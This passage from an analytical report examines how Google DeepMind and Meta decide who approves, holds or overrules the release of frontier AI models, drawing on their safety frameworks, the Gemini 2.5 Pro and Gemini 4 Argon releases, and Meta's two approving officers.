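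| Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles; another version 2.0 example | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King were co-chairs in April 2025 |
| Trust & Compliance Council | Google | The third version 2.0 example | None named |
| AGI Futures Council | Google and Alphabet | Advises management and the board | Senior managers and directors, not named |

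The Launch Review forum has the clearest power over release, but it is one of the two bodies about which Google has disclosed least. Legg is the lab's chief AGI scientist, so outsiders can at least form a view of how the AGI Safety Council might lean. The Launch Review forum could be made up mostly of safety researchers, or of product managers with a single safety researcher among them.

Neither the framework nor the description of the forum includes a voting rule, and who can halt a model depends on that rule. If the forum works by consensus, every member has a veto. If it votes by majority, a safety reviewer needs support from other members. If the chair decides after hearing everyone, the chair is the approver and the other members are advisers, however senior. Companies often run such meetings by informal consensus, which can give a determined objector a lot of power until someone senior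 overrules them.

Escalation is just as unclear. Google DeepMind mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight", which suggests that a disputed case goes to someone higher up. It could go to one of the councils, to Koray Kavukcuoglu as head of the lab, or to Sundar Pichai. An escalation procedure can protect a safety reviewer by giving her a second hearing, but it can also let a product team bypass her.

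The Launch Review forum is probably the "appropriate governance function" for most releases, since the framework requires a decision before external release and the forum approves releases. But Google may divide the work. For example, the AGI Safety Council could judge the safety case, and the forum could then check that the council had approved it, along with everything else a launch needs. The forum seems less likely to be the function for high-risk internal use, because a forum for launches is an odd place to decide whether Google's own engineers may use a model for security work. The word "appropriate" may be there because the function differs from case to case.

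Version 2.0 referred to "Google DeepMind" councils, whereas version 3.1 refers to Google throughout. This small change in wording makes the question more important, because if the lab no longer handles governance, the decision has moved to the parent company. The forum described in February 2026 still belonged to the lab, which is some evidence against such a move, but that description was published two months before version 3.1 and six months before the change of leadership.

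### What Google published about Gemini 3 and Argon

Google also publishes reports on individual models, which show the process in use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), issued in November, covers the risk areas in version 3.0 of the framework. The progress report describes it as documenting how the company tested Gemini 3 against the CCLs and "why we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". This clearly states that Google made a decision on safety grounds, but the "we" could be the Launch Review forum, a council, or the lab as a whole.

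Google gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access for testing and obtained assessments from independent evaluators including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. In control-structure terms, these outside groups supplied feedback but had no control action. A harsh finding from one of them might have persuaded Google to wait, but none is on record as having a vote on the release.

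Kavukcuoglu announced Argon on 30 September 2026 in *Gemini 4 Argon*. According to The Indian Express, Google first limited access to trusted cybersecurity partners because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities, and planned to extend it to paying customers later. Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for pre-release access to models, and was still adjusting the safeguards with early testers' help.

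This is the best public example of Google holding back a Gemini model for safety reasons. The hold was partial because some outsiders got the model at once while everyone else had to wait. Releasing a model to a closed group of security specialists also roughly fits what the framework means by a low-risk external deployment, which can go ahead without a full assessment. The case doesn't show that Google used this exception, but it suggests how the company can release a powerful model in stages, with a different decision at each one.

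*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post about the model's safety, followed on 13 October. The bylines on these posts only identify who wrote or signed them, so they don't establish who was in charge. Kavukcuoglu, the head of the lab, would presumably have announced Argon whether he had approved the release himself or had only heard that the forum had approved it.

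Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses misuse and loss of control separately. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which matters for internal use because substantial acceleration of AI progress is the test for the first ML R&D CCL. It also finds that some parts of the research are becoming automated while humans stay involved.

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the blogger thezvi quotes the model card's statement that the results of adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds", which he does not find very reassuring. If a model has to satisfy thresholds before launch, whoever sets them has a kind of halt authority and uses it in advance, perhaps months before anyone knows which model will fail. The person who can waive a threshold has a different power, which matters more when a launch date is close.

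He also notes that Google, in its summary, could not rule out that Argon had reached various thresholds. The approval step depends on whether the assessment "indicates" that a model has reached a threshold. A cautious company would treat a threshold it could not rule out as reached and send the model for approval, while a less cautious one could say that the tests had not shown anything yet. The choice between these readings may determine whether the governance function ever has to approve the residual risk.

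### Whether a framework should name the decision-maker

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, considers version 3.1 an improvement overall and likes its new lower thresholds and stronger security standard. But the researcher criticises the governance section for leaving out who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

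The framework does not answer these questions, which are almost the ones an outsider needs answered to trace the control chain. This criticism is about what Google tells the public, and an employee may know exactly whose signature a launch needs. The governance section describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", and a company that has launched this many models must have some routine for approving them.

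There is a reasonable case for naming a function instead of a particular body or officer, because large companies reorganise often. If Google had written in April 2026 that the chief executive of Google DeepMind must approve every safety case, the rule would have needed amending in August, when Kavukcuoglu took over without that title. Until then, people could have argued about whether the power had passed to him, stayed with Hassabis or lapsed. A rule that names a function still applies after such a change, because someone still has to perform the function. Naming a function also lets Google send a biological risk and a cyber risk to different experts.

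The word "appropriate" allows the company to choose the function after it knows what the answer is likely to be. If the AGI Safety Council seems ready to refuse, an executive might decide that the Trust & Compliance Council is more appropriate. There is no evidence that anyone at Google has done this, but a rule that allows it would give a safety reviewer little protection when she needed it.

Frequent reorganisation also does not fully justify leaving the approving bodies unnamed. Google has published four versions of the framework in two years and commits to reviewing it at least once a year, so it could correct an outdated name fairly quickly. Or it could keep the framework's general wording and maintain a separate, dated list of the bodies that perform each function and their chairs. Meta's framework assigns approval to a post, the Chief AI Officer, which works as long as the post exists.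 Google could do any of this without naming junior reviewers, who might have good reasons to stay anonymous.

### What California and the EU ask for

Two sets of rules now push Google to disclose more. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. They must describe their internal governance practices for following it, and how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not require them to name a committee or publish its voting rule. A general description may be enough, though a regulator could decide three sentences are too few.

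The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google signed in 2025, is more specific about responsibility. Signatories commit to defining, at all levels of the organisation, who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides independent assurance. Google's sentence about responsibilities "across all levels" probably came from the code, since the wording is so similar.

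But the code mainly requires companies to give this information to the European Commission's AI Office. They need to publish only a summary of the framework, and only if that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore know which body at Google approves a safety case while the public does not. That could still be useful, because after an incident the regulator can ask why that body did not act.

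*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI published separate documents to meet the two sets of rules, and that Google does not appear to have done so. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on allocating responsibility for risk management. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave the subject its own heading in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), with parts on defining responsibilities and allocating resources. Google's equivalent is the three sentences in version 3.1 of its framework.

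### The six questions for Google

1. Who assesses the risk? Google's own staff do, with some testing by outside evaluators. This is stated, in the framework and in the progress report.

2. Who approves release? The Launch Review forum does, which is stated, though it rests on one sentence from February 2026. That the forum also acts as the framework's "appropriate governance function" is inferred.

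3. Who can hold a release? The forum can, by withholding its approval. This is inferred from its role, because Google has not described what happens after a refusal. Kavukcuoglu can probably hold one too, which is also inferred.

4. Who can stop training or internal use? For high-risk internal use of a model at an ML R&D or misalignment threshold, a governance function can refuse, which is stated without saying who it is. For training, the framework has named nobody since version 2.0. Kavukcuoglu and Pichai could presumably order a stop as managers, which is inferred.

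5. Who can overrule them? Google states that escalation procedures exist but not where they lead. Pichai can probably overrule both the forum and Kavukcuoglu, which is inferred from the reporting line. Above him is Alphabet's board, whose legal powers come from company law and not from the framework.

6. Is there a dated record of the power being used? There is a partial one. Google limited Argon's release on 30 September 2026 and gave its cyber capabilities as the reason, so the date and the reason are both stated. The person or body that made the decision is missing, and nothing in the four frameworks identifies a case in which the governance function refused a model.

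## The Gemini 2.5 Pro release and the pull of Google's products

On 25 March 2025, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free, and it published its first safety document on the model 22 days later. Critics accused the company of breaking its promises to governments. Google replied that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model. The dispute was mostly about documents, but it bears on who can halt a model because someone at Google was willing to launch without them.

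### Counting the days

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google opens Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to everyone and publishes nothing about safety tests |
| 3 April | 9 | Gemini's head of product tells TechCrunch that the model has no card because the release is "experimental" |
| 9 April | 15 | A spokesperson tells Fortune that Google tested the model before release, but does not answer questions about the UK AI Security Institute |
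| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a model card for the preview version, with no mention of outside testers |
| 28 April | 34 | Google adds "third party external testers" to the card, without naming them |
| 27 June | 94 | Google updates the card and refers readers to a fuller technical report |
| 29 August | 157 | A spokesperson names the UK institute as a tester |

Most of the dates up to 28 April come from *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI. The group campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, so it isn't neutral, but other sources support parts of its timeline. The card is dated 16 April, and *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported its absence on 9 April.

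A model card is a short document on a model's abilities, limits and safety results. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and said that a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025) mentioned the technical report on 27 June, so the wait for it was at most 94 days.

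Google could count from the preview version, which PauseAI says was available on 16 April, the day the card came out. By that count, there was no delay. But PauseAI also describes the preview as essentially the same model the public had been using for three weeks. Google had tied each document to a release stage, and the first stage, despite its name, was already open to everyone.

The "experimental" label has some justification. An experimental model may change within weeks, which would make a detailed model card out of date, and Google could still withdraw or alter the model. These reasons answer a complaint about accuracy better than one about misuse, because how much harm people can do with a model depends on who can use it, and a free release to everyone gives about as much access as possible without publishing the weights.

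Reactions were harsh before and after the card appeared. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". After the card came out, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who found it "meager" and "worrisome". *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) relayed similar complaints about what it called a technical report, but this must have been the card, since Google was still promising the technical report.

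### Did Google break its Seoul commitments?

Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. PauseAI's charge concerns two of these commitments. Under commitment I, a company agrees to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under commitment VIII, it agrees to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment. The commitments were voluntary, and no country enforced them.

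PauseAI accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of commitment I by publishing late and leaving out external testing, but of explicitly violating commitment VIII by not saying whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked. British lawmakers took up the complaint in August. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes Google's reply that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Google also said it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments.

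The charge under commitment I is fairly weak, because a company can assess a model carefully, launch it, and publish the results a month later without breaking a promise to assess it first. The charge under commitment VIII is stronger. Google faced a direct question on 9 April but did not name the institute until 29 August, and even then it hardly explained how the model had been tested. Google's defenders could answer that the wording quoted by PauseAI sets no deadline. That is true, but on that reading a company could comply years after anyone needed the information.

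None of this establishes that Google skipped its tests. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, records Google's conclusion that 2.5 Pro did not reach the company's thresholds for autonomy or for instrumental reasoning, which might help a model deceive its developers. Google tested autonomy with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. So it ran at least some dangerous capability tests, but because the results appeared after the launch, they don't prove that Google ran the tests before it.

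The evidence for earlier testing is the spokesperson's statement of 9 April. *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI's background material for an open letter, describes that testing as internal. The August statement adds testing by the UK institute but gives no date. Google's statements fit a test in either February or May, which would be very different situations for a person deciding whether to approve a release. If the institute tested the model in February, Google had outside advice before the launch and kept quiet about it for months. If it tested the model in May, the public had been using the model for weeks before the institute's results came in.

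### What the release reveals about its approver

Google has not said who approved the March release. The Launch Review forum may have approved it, but Google's description of the forum dates from February 2026, almost a year later.

The model was released on 25 March and its card was published on 16 April, so we can infer that publishing a card was not a condition of release, or that someone waived the condition. The dates don't show what the approver had read. The test results may have been complete by 25 March, with only the writing left to do. If not, the approver was deciding without the feedback that the framework was supposed to provide.

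The framework may not have required anyone to accept the risk. Version 2.0, then in force, called for an approved safety case only before general availability, and only for a model that had reached a CCL. Google said 2.5 Pro had not reached one, and an experimental release was arguably not general availability. Whether a safety rule applied could therefore have depended on a product label. Version 3.0 removed that possibility in September 2025, a month after the lawmakers' complaint. The complaint may have prompted the change, but Google could equally have been planning it for months.

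Google's head of product for Gemini explained the missing card on 3 April, while the lab's safety leaders were talking publicly about something else. The day before, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, had described the lab as "prioritizing readiness, proactive risk assessment, and collaboration". Shane Legg, who leads the AGI Safety Council, was one of the four people who signed it. Reporters naturally put questions about a launch to the person launching the product, so this does not show that the product side controlled the release while the safety side only wrote about safety. But no one from the safety councils is on record as having cleared the model.

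Google seems to have since stopped publishing its model cards late. It launched Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, two of its smaller models, on 21 July 2026, and the list in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the same date for both cards. Publishing a card on launch day lets outsiders object sooner, but still only after the launch.

### How product goals reach the lab

On 11 June 2025, while the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro continued, Sundar Pichai created the title of chief AI architect for Koray Kavukcuoglu. According to Reuters, Pichai wrote that Kavukcuoglu would "accelerate how we bring our world-leading models into our products", and one of the goals was faster iteration. Kavukcuoglu was to move from London to California and report to both Pichai and Demis Hassabis, the head of the lab. The lab's most senior engineer thus had a written instruction from Hassabis's superior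 to get models into products faster.

The arrangement lasted until 5 August 2026, when Kavukcuoglu took over the lab and began reporting only to Pichai. He now also oversees the team that makes the Gemini app, which Google had moved into Google DeepMind. Josh Woodward runs the app. Google's *Featured authors* lists him as vice president for Google Labs, the Gemini app and AI Studio, a tool for developers, and Pichai and Hassabis both mention a "Josh" among the lab's leaders in their August messages. His reporting line for the app therefore probably runs through Kavukcuoglu. He may also report to James Manyika, because *Featured authors* lists Manyika as senior vice president for "Research, Labs, Technology & Society".

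Search and Cloud are outside Kavukcuoglu's remit as Pichai described it, but they depend on his models. Elizabeth Reid heads Search, where Gemini powers AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google Cloud sells access to Antigravity, a coding product that runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Hassabis says the Gemini app has more than 950 million monthly users. When a model is late, the heads of several businesses have reason to complain to Pichai, and they can do so without a formal role in approving models.

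Competition can also set the lab's priorities. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), citing The Information, reports that by April 2026 Google had formed a team to catch up on coding, with Kavukcuoglu and co-founder Sergey Brin directly involved. Brin urged staff to turn Google's models into "primary developers" of code.

Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, interviewed three engineers at the lab, who spoke anonymously and described the August change as moving power to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. One said that the company had been slowly taking reporting lines away from Hassabis. Another said that in the summer of 2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting and said that DeepMind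 would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a lab can choose its own research even if someone else sets its deadlines.

Customer contracts also matter. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter to Pichai against the deal. They apparently thought that he, rather than the head of the lab, could change it.

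### One executive, two goals

Suppose the safety team wants three more weeks to test whether a new model can help people make biological weapons, and the app team wants to launch before a rival does. If the teams belong to separate departments, the department heads argue their sides by email, fail to agree, and take the matter to Pichai, who has to choose. An investigator, a court or a new chief executive could later find the written objection, the written reply and a decision in Pichai's name.

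If both teams answer to one executive, that person can decide alone whether to launch on schedule or delay, and the calendar will show only the resulting date. The executive may have thought hard about the risk and made the right choice. But outsiders can't tell whether the launch date took priority over safety, because the conflict was never argued between two people who each had a reason to record it.

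Kavukcuoglu is probably in this position, though Google has not said so explicitly. Pichai's list of what he oversees does not mention safety, but safety researchers such as Legg work in the lab he runs, so they presumably answer to him ultimately. Hassabis had a similar mix of duties before him, although Kavukcuoglu also reported directly to Pichai, which complicated the arrangement. The August change therefore removed a possible source of written disagreement from a structure that already combined research with products.

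Separate departments don't guarantee a record, since their heads can settle things in an informal conversation. A single executive can also insist on minutes, and the Launch Review forum may keep excellent ones. The worry is that when a single executive decides, the record depends on the habits of the person whose decision it would document.

There is still a good argument for integration. Safety staff who work beside the model team can see problems while the model is still in training, when a fix may take an afternoon. A separate department that sees the model a week before launch can mostly just approve or reject it, and a rejection will be unpopular. In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google lists model training first among its safeguards, followed by protections that act while people use the model and by monitoring after launch. Outsiders could not easily have built the training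 safeguards. Earlier involvement also keeps correct warnings from arriving too late.

Successful early safety work leaves as little trace as a dropped objection. A dated list of the changes that safety staff requested, and what the model team did about each, would show which had happened. Google could keep such a list without separating safety staff from the model team.

Being close to a decision doesn't ensure influence over it. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June 2026 over the Pentagon deal. Nolan reports that Turner had argued against it internally for months, without success, and had tried to enlist Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. The dispute was about a customer, not whether a model was safe to release, and safety staff might have much more influence over release decisions. Still, Turner had the kind of inside access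 that the case for integration relies on, and he concluded that he had to leave.

Safety researchers could work with the model team throughout training while someone with no launch target gives the final approval. The case for integration supports the first part of this arrangement, but it is not a reason to let the person responsible for the product overrule the safety review.

### Shelving Gemini 3.5 Pro and restricting Argon

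In 2026 Google held back two of its top models within a few months. The comparison is useful because the reasons were so different.

| | Gemini 3.5 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| What Google held back | The public release, promised for June 2026 | General access, from 30 September to 13 October 2026 |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Google staff and testing partners | Google staff, vetted cyber defenders and the US government |
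| Main reason | Poor coding performance (reported) | Risk of misuse by hackers (stated) |
| Who spoke for the decision | Unnamed spokespeople | Kavukcuoglu |
| Who made the decision | Nobody named in the reports | Nobody named in the reports |

At Google's developer conference in May, Pichai promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for the following month, but it didn't arrive. In late June, Google added more programming examples to the training data, but performance improved less than it had hoped, and the company restarted training. Bloomberg reported this account, according to Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations*. *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) also names coding as part of the problem. Alphabet's shares fell about 4% on 16 July.

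Google said in July that it was testing the model with partners. In August it said the model was still in testing, and admitted to Nolan that it needed to improve at coding and at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. By then Google had missed three deadlines for the model.

The claim that Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm. According to a Chinese report of 11 August, 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), the firm wrote that Google might have shelved the model internally and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. This was a guess by outsiders, and the report includes no confirmation from Google. Later events gave the guess some support, since Google's next flagship was Gemini 4 Argon.

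No source gives safety as a reason for the delay. Google did show that it could hold back a flagship model for months, past a date its chief executive had announced, with investors watching. This matters for safety because people sometimes doubt that a company under this much pressure could delay a model for any reason. But a weak model is easier to delay than one that is ready, impressive and possibly dangerous. Product teams don't want a weak model either, and Google may have had no finished model to launch while it was retraining this one.

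Argon came closer to that test. Kavukcuoglu wrote on 30 September that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach", as quoted in Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. At first, only vetted cybersecurity experts got the model, through the Fairwind Program. Google gave no date for general access, although Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reported that paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would come first. On 13 October, after 13 days of restricted access, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

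The US government's actions may partly explain those 13 days. In June, the government had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models already in public use, and it then set up a voluntary process for vetting powerful models before release. Google took part with Argon, and Pichai signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House the day before the announcement. No one has described a formal government veto over Argon, but Google had just seen what might happen to a company that released a model too freely. An executive could have restricted Argon to satisfy officials, to protect hospitals and banks from hackers, or both.

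Google had already restricted releases in this way. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) reported that in July it limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised security model, to governments and selected partners. A later cyber model went out through Fairwind. By September, restricting Argon may have been close to routine. If so, the main decision was to treat a general-purpose flagship like a specialised cyber tool. Someone had to make that decision, and it would have cost Google more than the earlier restrictions because it kept the whole model from paying customers.

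Neither hold seems to have stopped use inside the company. Google said in May that its staff were already using Gemini 3.5 Pro. Several thousand employees were using Argon when Google announced it, according to Mynavi News' *Google、次世代フロンティアAIモデル「Gemini 4 Argon」発表 100万トークン出力に対応* (2026). They used it for work such as moving code into Rust, a programming language designed to prevent certain memory errors. Using Argon internally can be consistent with judging it too risky for general release, since Google can monitor its employees far more closely than the public. But it is unclear who could have stopped the internal use if the monitoring had found a problem.

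The documents came faster than in 2025. On 13 October, Dragan and Popa published their post on Argon's safety two hours after Kavukcuoglu announced general access. Kavukcuoglu signed the announcements of both the restriction and its end, but it is still unclear who decided.

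## Meta's framework and the two officers who approve a model

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* requires the Chief AI Officer to approve the deployment of a frontier model. That officer is Alexandr Wang, whose lab also builds the models. A Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under him, runs the risk assessment. Outsiders can therefore name the person responsible for approving a release at Meta, but not at Google, which leaves the decision to a "governance function" that it does not name. But Meta's framework contains two different rules about whether the Director can approve a model alone, and no rule for a disagreement between the two officers.

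The latest text appears to be version 2, dated 7 April 2026, which still applied when Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) came out in July. Meta has committed to updating the framework at least every twelve months.

### From a plan to a decision

Meta divides the procedure into three stages, "anticipate", "evaluate and mitigate", and "decide". They apply to any general-purpose model that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, or that is likely to be more capable than existing models in an area of catastrophic risk. Those areas are cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system.

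In the first stage, staff write down what they expect the model to be able to do and how Meta plans to deploy it. Meta distinguishes five kinds of deployment: to its own staff, to a few vetted outsiders, to a small percentage of product users, to everyone through Meta's products, and to anyone who wants to download the weights. Staff also pick a group of comparable models. If the new model outperforms that group during training, it gets further tests. Experts hold workshops to develop threat scenarios, which are specific ways a model could help cause a catastrophe.

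The deployment plan affects how demanding the later tests are. If Meta intends to publish the weights, testers have to retrain the model for dangerous tasks, because anyone who downloads it could do the same. Testers can skip this step if the model will only answer questions in an app.

In the second stage, testers usually examine a version of the model without safeguards to find out how dangerous it could be at worst. The two officers then assign it one of three risk thresholds: "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". The model team adds safeguards, and testers check whether they work.

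The last stage starts with an estimate of the residual risk. The research or product teams review it, along with people from other disciplines "as needed". An officer can then ask for more tests, demand more safeguards, or approve the model.

### One model rated "high"

Suppose Meta had trained the hypothetical model from the Google example, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Meta plans to put the model in the Meta AI app without releasing its weights.

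The product team wants to try the model on a small percentage of users first. Because the model is probably better at hacking than Meta's earlier models, staff must run a preliminary assessment. If they find materially higher risk than before, they have to delay the trial until the safeguards are good enough.

Testers also give the model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If it solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and will not deploy it in the planned form until testers have finished a harder set. On paper this is the firmest hold in the framework, because the score triggers it without an order from any officer.

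In the harder set, the model breaks into a simulated corporate network without setting off an alarm, and the officers confirm the "high" rating. Meta must hold the model until it has "defined, implemented and validated" safeguards that bring the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor accounts for misuse, or reserve the full capabilities for companies that defend software. The hold could last a week or a year, depending on how quickly Meta gets the safeguards working and who judges whether they work.

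The officer then decides whether to deploy the model, and can send it back for more tests or safeguards any number of times. After approval, the model can still fail a separate risk review that Meta requires for every new launch.

The model can therefore be held at five points. Wang takes part in at least two of them, the rating and the final decision, and he oversees the whole evaluation process. Only the launch review seems to be outside his authority.

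The procedure is much less detailed after launch. Meta promises to monitor the safeguards and to update its published safety report after a major incident, but the framework has no step for withdrawing a model. Meta could still switch this model off, because it runs on Meta's own servers. If engineers make a change that Meta considers "non-material", the new version keeps the old rating and needs safeguards at least as strong. Meta doesn't say who decides what counts as material.

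### What happened to the instruction to stop development

The invented model never reaches "critical", the threshold at which Meta (2025) once promised to stop development. That promise was in version 1.1 of the document, then called the *Frontier AI Framework*.

| | Version 1.1, February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Label for a critical model | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
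| What makes a model critical | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | The same, or its continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| When development may continue | Once Meta has identified adequate safeguards | Once safeguards are in place and validated |
| Label for a high-risk model | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
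| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or, in one passage, either officer |

In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta said it would "stop development and implement the measures" in its table of thresholds if a model reached the critical threshold and "cannot be mitigated". Version 2 has almost the same sentence but omits "stop development and". Meta also dropped a promise to pause development while it investigated whether a catastrophe was possible.

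Meta's framework still contains a conditional duty to stop. In the text that explains the thresholds, Meta writes that it will continue to develop a critical model only if the risk assessments are complete and validated safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". It describes the security that such a model needs as "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because so few people could have access to the weights. Anyone who applied this passage strictly would have to pause the work, whatever the label in the table.

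But the table is looser and allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase Meta does not define there. An executive could cite the table to continue a training run that a safety reviewer wanted to stop under the explanatory text.

Some of the changes make the rules stricter. Under version 1.1, a model was critical only if it was the essential factor in a threat scenario. Under version 2, it is enough that developing the model further could make it a material factor, so more models could reach the critical threshold. Version 1.1 also let development resume once someone had identified adequate safeguards, whereas version 2 requires Meta to build and test them. However, the order that would follow a critical rating is less absolute in version 2. Whether version 2 is weaker overall depends mostly on how honestly the two officers, or people who work for them,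 judge the safeguards, as they now do for both labels.

Meta was fairly open about the change. Its change log states that the critical threshold went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", whereas Google had announced version 3.0 of its framework without mentioning that it had dropped its own sentence about a hold. But Meta's public announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on 8 April, called the new framework "more rigorous" and left out the change to the critical threshold.

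### If the two officers disagree

Meta's framework describes the two officers' authority in three different ways, and the difference matters only if the officers disagree. They assign the risk threshold together, because the passage on risk ratings joins them with "and". The passage on the final decision uses "or", so either can approve the model. A later passage on accountability makes deployment subject to "the approval of the Chief AI Officer".

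| | If either officer may approve | If the Chief AI Officer must approve |
|---|---|---|
| The Director wants to hold, the Chief AI Officer wants to release | Meta can release the model | Meta can release the model |
| The Director wants to release, the Chief AI Officer wants to hold | Meta can release the model | Meta must hold the model |

The two passages may be compatible. Wang might delegate approval of minor updates to the Director and approve important launches himself. Or the Director might approve the risk assessment while Wang approves the deployment. Either would be sensible, but Meta hasn't published such an arrangement.

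On both readings, the Director cannot stop a release that Wang wants, because Wang can approve the model himself after consulting the "relevant teams". The Director can demand another month of tests, but Wang can approve the model without them. The Director's refusal is in effect advice, even though the framework lists it among the Director's powers.

The Director may have more leverage over the rating. If "and" means that both officers must agree, the Director could block the "moderate or lower" rating, which allows broad deployment without specific safeguards. The framework has no tie-breaking rule, so a deadlock would leave the model unrated and presumably held. But the other officer is the Director's supervisor, who could insist, reassign the work, or replace the Director with someone more agreeable.

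The framework does not require anyone to put an objection in writing or show it to the board. A written objection would at least leave a record that Wang approved the model against the advice of the official in charge of risk.

### Who holds the two posts

*Alexandr Wang*, a profile on Meta's website, gives his title as Chief AI Officer and describes him as the leader of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's safety reports name that lab as the developer of the Muse Spark models. Meta's own pages therefore show that one executive leads development and approves deployment.

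He also promotes the results. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September 2026, he told Bloomberg it was the company's biggest jump yet (as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) had presented the July release as part of a faster push under Wang. Such praise is normal for an executive, but it shows how much of his reputation depends on launches.

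Meta has not named the Director of Alignment and Risk in the framework or in its descriptions of how it governed the Muse Spark releases. The first report on the model lists Summer Yue as the contact, the second lists Nathaniel Li and Yue, and the third lists only Li. None of the reports gives either person's title, and the contact for a technical report is not necessarily the official responsible for it.

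The Director's missing name is a smaller problem than Google's missing body, because the Director's duties are published. But without the name, it is hard to judge how much authority the Director has in practice. A Director with a long record in safety research and a direct line to the board could probably delay a model despite having no formal veto, while one whom Wang had promoted a month earlier might not try.

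The Director may also depend on safety staff who report to other people. In June 2026 Meta hired the founders and team of Virtue AI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. Two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in Wang's lab, and the third, Sanmi Koyejo, to the head of Meta's fundamental research group. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* takes these reporting lines from Axios. By 2 October they had all left. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". Neither account connects the departures to a dispute over a model, so they are only slight evidence about the control chain. They do suggest that some of the people best placed to warn the Director reported to someone else and left within four months.

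### Checks outside Wang's lab

The mandatory launch review covers the whole company, from Facebook features to AI models. It must show that a launch's risks are sufficiently mitigated and verify beforehand that the safeguards exist. Read literally, this requirement gives whoever runs the review a veto over a model that Wang has approved.

Meta describes the review in one sentence, which leaves the scope of that veto unclear. The reviewers might be able to reject Wang's view that a model's biological risks are acceptable, or they might only check that the filter he promised is switched on. In the second case, a model could pass even if its filter was too weak. Meta also does not identify the reviewers or the person who hears an appeal.

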